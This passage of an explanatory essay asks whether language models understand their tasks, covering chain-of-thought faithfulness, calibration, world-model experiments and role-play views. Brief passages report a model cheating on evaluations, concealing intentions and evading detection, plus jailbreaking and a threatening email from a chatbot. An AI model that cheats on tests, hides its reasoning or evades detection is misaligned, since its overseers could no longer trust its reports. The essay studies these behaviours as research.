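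A hint is a small addition to a question the model might have answered without it, so these rates may not apply to long problems that require written working. Other experiments change the chain of thought itself. In one described in *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the final answer stays the same after someone inserts a serious mistake, the model probably did not depend on that step. According to *Lie to Me*, faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A study of three reasoning models found them substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but it used only one kind of hint, an answer suggested by the user.

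Anthropic's researchers have also compared a model's explanation with the computation behind it. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the network with a more interpretable approximation, followed which internal features affected which others, and checked some of the connections by changing the features in the original model. They found two main parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, which together gave 95.

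When the researchers asked the model how it had got this result, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, as taught in schools. This method is correct and appears often in text written by people, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. Their tracing method works well for only some prompts and can miss parts of the computation, so the account of the two paths may be incomplete.

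An unfaithful chain of thought can still be useful to a tester. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought and saw the model reason about its test environment. METR also praises OpenAI for not penalizing models for the content of their chains of thought, because such penalties could teach models to conceal their intentions.

### When a model's confidence is informative

Some of a model's reports about itself are informative. A well-calibrated model, for example, is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 0.7. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also introduced the method of asking a model whether a proposed answer is correct and reading the probability it gives to "True", which they found useful for spotting wrong answers. A user can check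 calibration without knowing how the network works, by collecting enough answers and comparing their probabilities with how often they are right.

Asking a model to state its confidence can be much less informative. Gekhman and colleagues had their models write a probability or a score, which worked badly for their factual questions. Hu and Levy cite a 2022 study in which the confidence or doubt that chatbots expressed was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct.

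A score can also rank answers well without being calibrated. In the Volvo example, Gemma gave a probability of at least 0.92 to both "Volvo" and "BMW", at most one of which can be right. But it scored "Stellantis" far below the others. A user could rely on these scores to rule out some answers, but shouldn't read 0.94 as a 94% chance that "BMW" is correct.

### What further access can settle

Someone who sees only a model's answers can never fully determine how it would answer other questions. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, its success rate on similar questions could still be as low as 86%, because a model with that rate would get all 20 right about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Its success rate on different kinds of questions is even less certain. For example, a model that adds numbers correctly might be using a general method, or one that fails for numbers longer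 than any in the test. More varied questions can rule out some methods, but any finite set of answers is compatible with many.

Harding and Sharadin's test of whether a model is "trying" has the same limitation. It also needs changes that leave the task the same, and not every task has them. In translation, for example, almost any change to the sentence changes the correct translation. No test of outputs can separate two abilities that would produce the same outputs under all conditions.

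Token probabilities show how close the model came to giving another answer, even one too unlikely to turn up in samples. They also allow less demanding tests, such as those of Hu and Levy. But they apply only to a particular prompt and do not show why the model prefers one answer.

Fine-tuning can show that a failure was due to the prompt or to the model's habits. If a few dozen examples are enough to make a model do a complicated task well, even on questions unlike the examples, it probably had most of the ability already. The Codex team's definition relies on this inference. The inference is weaker when the training is longer, because the examples may have taught the ability, as they did for Petrov and colleagues' sorting network. One control is to take a network of the same design with no pre-training and train it on the same examples. If it does as well, the pre-trained model's success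 is not evidence of an earlier ability.

A probe can detect information in a model's activations even when that information never affects the answer. Gekhman and colleagues' probe therefore shows only that the information is present. To show that the model uses it, researchers would have to change the activations, as in the function vector experiments. Even so, results of this kind apply only to the prompts the researchers tested.

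Some questions concern the developer's systems as well as the network. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see, and METR takes this as a sign that OpenAI would notice more dangerous behaviour. If a later model seemed to cheat less, METR would want to know whether it had stopped or had learned to avoid detection. METR says a normal evaluation before release cannot settle this, because the answer would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

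## Does doing a task show that the model understands it?

Suppose a model answers correctly that ice floats on water because ice is less dense. Someone who says the model understands this could mean that it gives the right answer for the right reason. In that case it should also answer that ice sinks in pure alcohol, which is less dense than ice. They could mean that the network contains an internal model of the subject, such as activations that represent the densities and help determine the answer. Or they could mean that the words "ice" and "water" mean something to the model and are not just marks that it puts in a likely order.

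One of these claims can be true without the others. A pocket calculator adds correctly by a sound method, but few people think the digits mean anything to it.

### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Their argument has three premises:

1. Such a model has access only to the form of language, which is to say the words and the order they come in.
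2. Meaning is a relation between this form and something outside language, such as the things people talk about and what they intend to communicate.
3. Nobody can work out this relation from the form alone.

To support the third premise, they imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, each with one English speaker. The octopus has never seen land, but it is so good at finding patterns in the signals that it can eventually reply in place of one of the speakers. Its small talk might fool the other speaker. But if it had to pick out a coconut from a row of objects, neither its skill with the word "coconut" nor what it had learned about other words would help, because it does not know what the words refer to.

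Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "justice", which has no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine", which could not exist. Even the meaning of an ordinary term such as "postage stamp" does not depend on a particular kind of object. A country could have stamps that were made of clear glass, were too small to see, or existed only online. Something is a stamp, roughly, because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. According to this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts, and text contains a great deal of information about those relations.

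If this is right, the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means but not other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. Piantadosi and Hill compare the octopus to people who do not know that water is H₂O. Those people could not identify water by its chemical composition, but the word still means something to them.

However, relations alone may not settle what words are about. A street map without names could fit every city with the same layout. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) holds that even theories that explain meaning through inference need some link to the world, such as someone pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat". This demand is reasonable, but meeting it may take very little. The more detailed a map is, the fewer cities it fits, and a few street names may be enough to identify all the other streets. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study in which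 a model trained on text had learned much of how colours relate to one another, and another in which a few examples were enough to match a model's concepts to the real things. If a few such links are enough, a model can learn most of the relation in premise 3 from text and needs outside help only to connect its concepts to the world.

Another reply accepts that words need to refer to things but denies that each speaker has to connect them personally. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community that uses the name. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that language models may inherit reference in much the same way from the people who wrote their training text. But someone who picks up a name usually intends to use it for whatever other people use it for, and critics doubt that a model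 intends anything. Piantadosi and Hill answer that a model's output comes from internal states with conceptual roles and that large models probably do some implicit planning, but in 2022 this was still largely conjecture.

The first premise, that the model learns only from text, also describes GPT-3 better than it does many current systems. Some models also learn from images, and reinforcement learning on code gives a model some contact with what programs do when they run. Neither shows that a model grasps meaning, but Bender and Koller's argument does not rule it out for these models.

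Researchers disagree on the answer. In a 2022 survey cited by *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the language-processing researchers who took part agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### A machine that looks up every reply

The octopus argument is about what a system can learn. A separate question is whether good answers are enough to show intelligence, however the system came to give them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine to argue that they are not.

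A team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly, and stores the list in a machine. To keep the replies consistent, the team might model them on one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When a tester types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence, B. When the tester types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence.

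This machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The games would look brilliant, but they would not be evidence of the copier's skill at chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. He does not require that process to resemble a human one, and he counts Martians with very different psychological mechanisms as intelligent. By this standard, a transformer's differences from a brain are not in themselves a reason to deny that it is intelligent.

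*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If this is right, the machine is not a counterexample to judging intelligence by behaviour, because someone could in principle detect the lack from its behaviour alone.

Nobody could build the machine, in any case. Block assumes that there are about 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them, which gives

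(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. By comparison, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters hold about 3 × 10¹² bits if each takes up 16 bits. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. This is a fair defence of his argument, but it limits what the argument can tell us about real systems. When a language model gives sensible replies to thousands of new questions, we can be certain that it is not looking them all up.

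A model that does a task well could still be using a mixture of memorized passages and shallow rules. Block mentions a hybrid machine like this, with a smaller store of conversations and some tricks from ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. ELIZA searched for key words in order of importance, and might answer "My father is afraid of everybody" with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Such rules fail when a question departs from the cases they fit, as BERT's shortcuts did on McCoy and colleagues' new examples. Correct answers to varied, unfamiliar questions are therefore better evidence against a hybrid machine than a longer test of the usual kind. But no finite test rules out every set of tricks, which is one reason to look inside the network.

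### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The legal moves depend on the colours of discs all over the board, and one move can flip many discs.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. The model's predictions were still highly accurate, and it could not have memorized the possible games because there are far too many of them.

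The researchers then trained probes, like the one Gekhman and colleagues used to find hidden knowledge, to read the state of each square from the network's activations. The probes could largely reconstruct the board. To test whether this board affected the output, the researchers changed the activations so that a probe would read one disc as the opposite colour, without changing the list of moves. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network could not have been recalling games from its training data.

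Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe, which left some doubt about how much of their result came from the probe itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a much simpler, linear probe was enough if it distinguished the discs of the player about to move from those of the opponent, instead of black from white. Representing the board this way would let the network apply the same rules on every turn. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled boards.

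These results show that learning to predict a sequence can lead a network to build and use a model of whatever produces the sequence. They do not show that a general language model does this for every subject it can discuss. The Othello networks saw an enormous number of games that all followed the same few exact rules, while text about most subjects is less regular and contains mistakes.

### Taxi routes and a map of Manhattan

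Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, got a less favourable result. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a series of turns. The most accurate model, trained on random walks through the streets, chose a legal next turn 99% of the time. The researchers then had it generate rides and drew a map on which all of its turns would be possible. The map looked little like Manhattan. The model also did much worse when forced to take detours. The researchers concluded that it had not learned the street map.

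The reconstructed map exaggerates small errors. In a later run of this test, the network made at least one illegal move in 8.5% of rides. At that rate, a thousand rides would add at least 85 illegal moves to the map, even though more than 900 of the rides would be legal.

Such errors could come from a false map, but a network with a correct map could also make them if it lost track of where it was. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the version trained on random walks and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the activations when the taxi was there. To test whether the network used this information, they "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination, but in different directions. While the taxi was at one, they subtracted that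 intersection's vector from the activations and added the other's. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that would have been right from the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when they used the vectors of random intersections.

The errors arose when the network confused intersections. It stores the vectors for 4,516 intersections in a small part of its activations, so they overlap. Long rides that are still far from the destination were very rare in training. On these rides, the signal for the current position gets weaker and the interference stronger, so the network may choose a turn that would be legal at a different intersection. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of rides with detours that reached their destination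 rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

Vafa and colleagues had also used a more formal test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 such pairs of routes, and the network failed the test on 94 of them. In every pair, the activations after both routes identified the correct intersection, so the problem arose later in the ride.

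But this defence covers only the network trained on random walks. Vafa and colleagues had also trained networks on the shortest routes, and on shortest routes with some random variation. Beckmann and colleagues' measurements suggest that such networks really do lack a good map:

| Training rides | Intersections identifiable from the activations | Rides without an illegal move | Rides with detours that arrived |
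|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with variation | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

The network trained on the shortest routes was also smaller than the other two, so the table does not fully isolate the effect of the data. But the second and third networks were the same size, and their results were very different. A taxi that always takes the best route rarely shows what happens after a wrong turn, so the training data did little to teach the network the rest of the map.

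*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) gives two more reasons why the original test may have underestimated such networks. It reports that networks with more layers did substantially better, and it uses test trips that don't require planning further ahead than the training rides did, so that a failure to plan isn't mistaken for a flaw in the map.

### Orbits without Newton's law

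Piantadosi and Hill compared learning concepts from text to working out gravity from measurements of the moon's movements, since gravity produced the movements just as human concepts produced the text. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried something close to this with a transformer. They trained it to predict the orbits of planets, then tested whether it had learned the law that causes them:

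F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The test relies on how a model generalizes from a few new examples. Suppose researchers fine-tune the model on two examples from the same pair of bodies, a force of 1 at distance 1 and a force of 0.25 at distance 2. A model that had learned Newton's law should predict a force of 1/9, or about 0.11, at distance 3. One that continued the line through the two points would predict −0.5.

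The transformer predicted orbits accurately but did not generalize as Newton's law requires. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, reports that this was true even with up to 20 billion training tokens and describes the reason as unclear.

Predicting a planet's position accurately does not require Newton's law. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force, and his description is enough to predict where a planet will be next. But it can't be used to work out how an apple falls. The transformer may similarly have learned the shape of orbits without their cause. If so, it has a model, but of a narrower subject than the researchers had in mind. The difference matters in practice, because Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on this kind of test also did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depended on the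 same underlying rules.

They also applied the test to Othello and found that models tended to generalize according to which next moves were legal. This is a cruder way to sort boards than by the position of every disc, because two different boards can allow the same next moves. The earlier results still stand, since a network that recorded only the legal next moves could not have kept track of the rest of the game. Beckmann and colleagues found both kinds of information in the taxi network. Intersections with the same legal turns had similar vectors, but the network could still distinguish them. When it did confuse two intersections, the similarity limited the damage, because a turn that was legal at one was often legal at the other.

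### Correct definitions, wrong examples

The experiments above used small networks that had learned one subject. Researchers usually have to judge a general language model by its answers. A teacher might take a student's good definition of a concept as a sign that the student understands it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) tested whether this inference works for language models.

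They tested seven models on 32 concepts. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to use the concept, for example by deciding whether something was an instance of it, writing a new instance, or editing one. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. The researchers named such failures after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They measure them with the potemkin rate:

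potemkin rate = questions about using the concept answered wrongly / all such questions, given a correct definition

The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but their potemkin rates were high in every subject, meaning that they often misapplied concepts they had defined correctly. People also sometimes misapply a concept they can define. But Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams designed for people rely on people's typical misunderstandings. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that people do not, a question that reveals a student's misunderstanding may not reveal the model's.

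The result is good evidence that a correct definition does not guarantee correct use. It is weaker evidence that the models lacked the concepts, because using a concept often requires other abilities. For example, a model needs information about how words sound to find a rhyme, but its tokens represent spelling. Hu and Frank showed how such demands can hide an ability, especially in weaker models. A comparison with people who answered the same questions would help to distinguish hard questions from a real gap between defining a concept and using it.

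The strictness of the test also matters. In one analysis, Mancoridis and colleagues counted a concept as understood only if the model correctly answered ten further questions about using it. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would have only a 35% chance of passing. Someone who saw only the 35% figure might conclude that the model usually misunderstands concepts, even though it usually applies them correctly.

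The potemkin failures might also occur because the model internally represents the definition it has just written but fails to act on it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues found this kind of gap with rules in prompts, and Lepori and colleagues reported a similar one in 2026. A definition the model has written is also part of its context, so the same could happen there, but nobody has shown that this caused the potemkin failures.

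### One believer or many characters?

When a person defines a term correctly and then gives a wrong example, we ask what that person really thinks. A language model may not have a single view to ask about, because it learned to predict text by people who disagree with one another, and a prompt can make it write like a doctor, a conspiracy theorist or a character in a novel.

In September 2022 a researcher who writes as janus published *Simulators*, an essay that compares a model such as GPT-3 to the laws of physics. The laws govern how a scene develops but have no goals, though people in the scene may have them. The essay calls the trained network the simulator and the characters in the text it generates simulacra. It argues that a model trained to predict can simulate characters with any goals and any level of skill up to its own. The philosopher David Chalmers had already compared GPT-3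 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, developed the idea and suggested a test based on the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, and finally asks what it was. The user then has the chatbot generate that last answer again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answers so far fit both a violin and a cello, and that the chatbot gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In ten attempts it would name the violin about six times and the cello about four. A person who had thought of a violin would name it every time, but the chatbot had never chosen an object and only gave answers consistent with its earlier ones.

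Shanahan and colleagues compare the chatbot's character to the object in this game. The conversation so far is compatible with many characters, and each new sentence rules some of them out. They conclude that it makes little sense to speak literally of the chatbot's beliefs, and that "it is role-play all the way down". In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says this framing may let people describe chatbots in human terms with less risk of being misled.

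The test shows only that the model had not settled on that object. If the user asked for the capital of France and generated the answer ten times, a good model would say "Paris" every time. As Shanahan and colleagues point out, a chatbot could easily pass the test by writing its choice in hidden notes. A reasoning model can do this in its chain of thought, as long as the harness keeps those notes in the context.

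Role-play does not make the abilities unreal either. An actor can play a surgeon without knowing surgery because someone else wrote the lines. A model that plays a doctor and answers a new question has no script, so the medical information has to come from the network or the prompt. Shanahan and colleagues themselves compare the chatbot to an improviser and say that the simulator has at least the combined abilities of its characters. The network may even need abilities that none of the writers of its training text had. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The person who wrote the list only had to multiply the primes, but a model that predicts them from the product has to factor it, which is much harder.

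A separate question is whether a perfect simulation of someone who understands would itself understand. Block imagined a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a philosopher's body and so produces everything the philosopher would write. In Block's opinion, it would be calculating particles, not doing philosophy. A language model is a poor match for that computer because it produces the philosopher's next sentence from the earlier ones, not from a description of particles. Its task is more like that of a person continuing the argument.

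### How post-training changes the speaker

Both *Simulators* and the role-play paper were mainly about base models. Post-training makes one character, the assistant, much more likely than the others. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good answers but penalizes the model for moving too far from the base model's probabilities. If training reached the best possible compromise, the result would be

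new P(answer) ∝ old P(answer) × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose that people often repeat a myth, so a base model gives the myth a probability of 0.8 and the correct answer 0.2. The correct answer earns a reward of 1, the myth earns 0, and β is 0.25. The correct answer's share is multiplied by exp(4), or about 55, and its new probability is 0.93. The information needed for the correct answer was there all along, and the reward made the model write more like the people who get it right.

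This fits the role-play view quite well. The assistant is one of the characters the base model could already produce, and users can still bring out others by "jailbreaking" the chatbot, which means getting around its training with a clever prompt. But a character that gives the same answers in almost every conversation is much closer to a single believer than a base model is, at least if the wording of the questions does not affect its answers too much.

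The view fits less well when models are trained further with reinforcement learning. A reasoning model may choose a step because similar steps led to correct solutions in training, whether or not any human writer would have taken it. Asking what a character would write next is then a poor guide to the model's output, and asking what earned a reward may be a better one. When a chatbot can send emails or use other tools, a person who receives a threatening email from it has the same problem whether the chatbot is playing an agent or is one. Shanahan and colleagues also accept that the difference starts to look "a little moot" in such cases.

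### Which claims can experiments decide?

Experiments can largely settle whether a model gives right answers for the right reasons, once someone specifies which reasons count as right. Researchers can change a fact that should matter and see whether the answer changes, as in Harding and Sharadin's test, or edit the activations thought to represent the reason. A model's own explanation is not enough, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition showed. The results apply only to the kinds of question they test, so a model may reason soundly about floating ice but use a shortcut for floating ships.

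Experiments can also test for an internal model, but "Does it have a world model?" is too vague a question, because a yes or no would hide differences between abilities. Beckmann and colleagues suggest asking instead about world modeling, meaning the separate abilities that let a network represent its surroundings, keep track of its position and decide what to do. The taxi network was good at representing its surroundings but less reliable at tracking its position. The networks trained on shortest routes had a usable representation of the direction to their destination but hardly any map.

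Philosophers have proposed conditions under which such a structure counts as a representation. Beckmann and colleagues take two from Nicholas Shea and Iwan Williams: the relations among the internal states must match the relations among the things they represent, and the system must use that match. They argue that the taxi network meets both conditions, citing the recovered streets and the teleportation test.

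It is less clear that the network represents Manhattan itself. A different city with the same intersections and the same possible turns would have produced the same training data, so nothing inside the network could distinguish the two. If the network does represent Manhattan, this must be partly because its data came from there, the kind of link Mandelkern and Linzen rely on for words. Williams argued in 2026 that a match in structure can give a model's states content about the real world only if it explains the model's success at some task. He also raised the problem that a language model's tasks seem to begin and end with text. A system that uses tools to book a real taxi would have a better claim to meet his condition than one that only writes directions.

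Experiments can help decide whether a model's words mean something only after researchers choose a theory of meaning. Under conceptual role theory, they should study how the model's internal states relate to one another. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Ellie Pavlick likewise wants to settle the debate about grounding by studying representations instead of relying on thought experiments alone. Under a theory that requires a causal link between words and things, researchers should study how the model got its data and what it can act on. Other people think understanding a word requires a conscious experience of grasping it. No experiment described here can test for that, because a network without any experience could have the same representations and pass the same tests.
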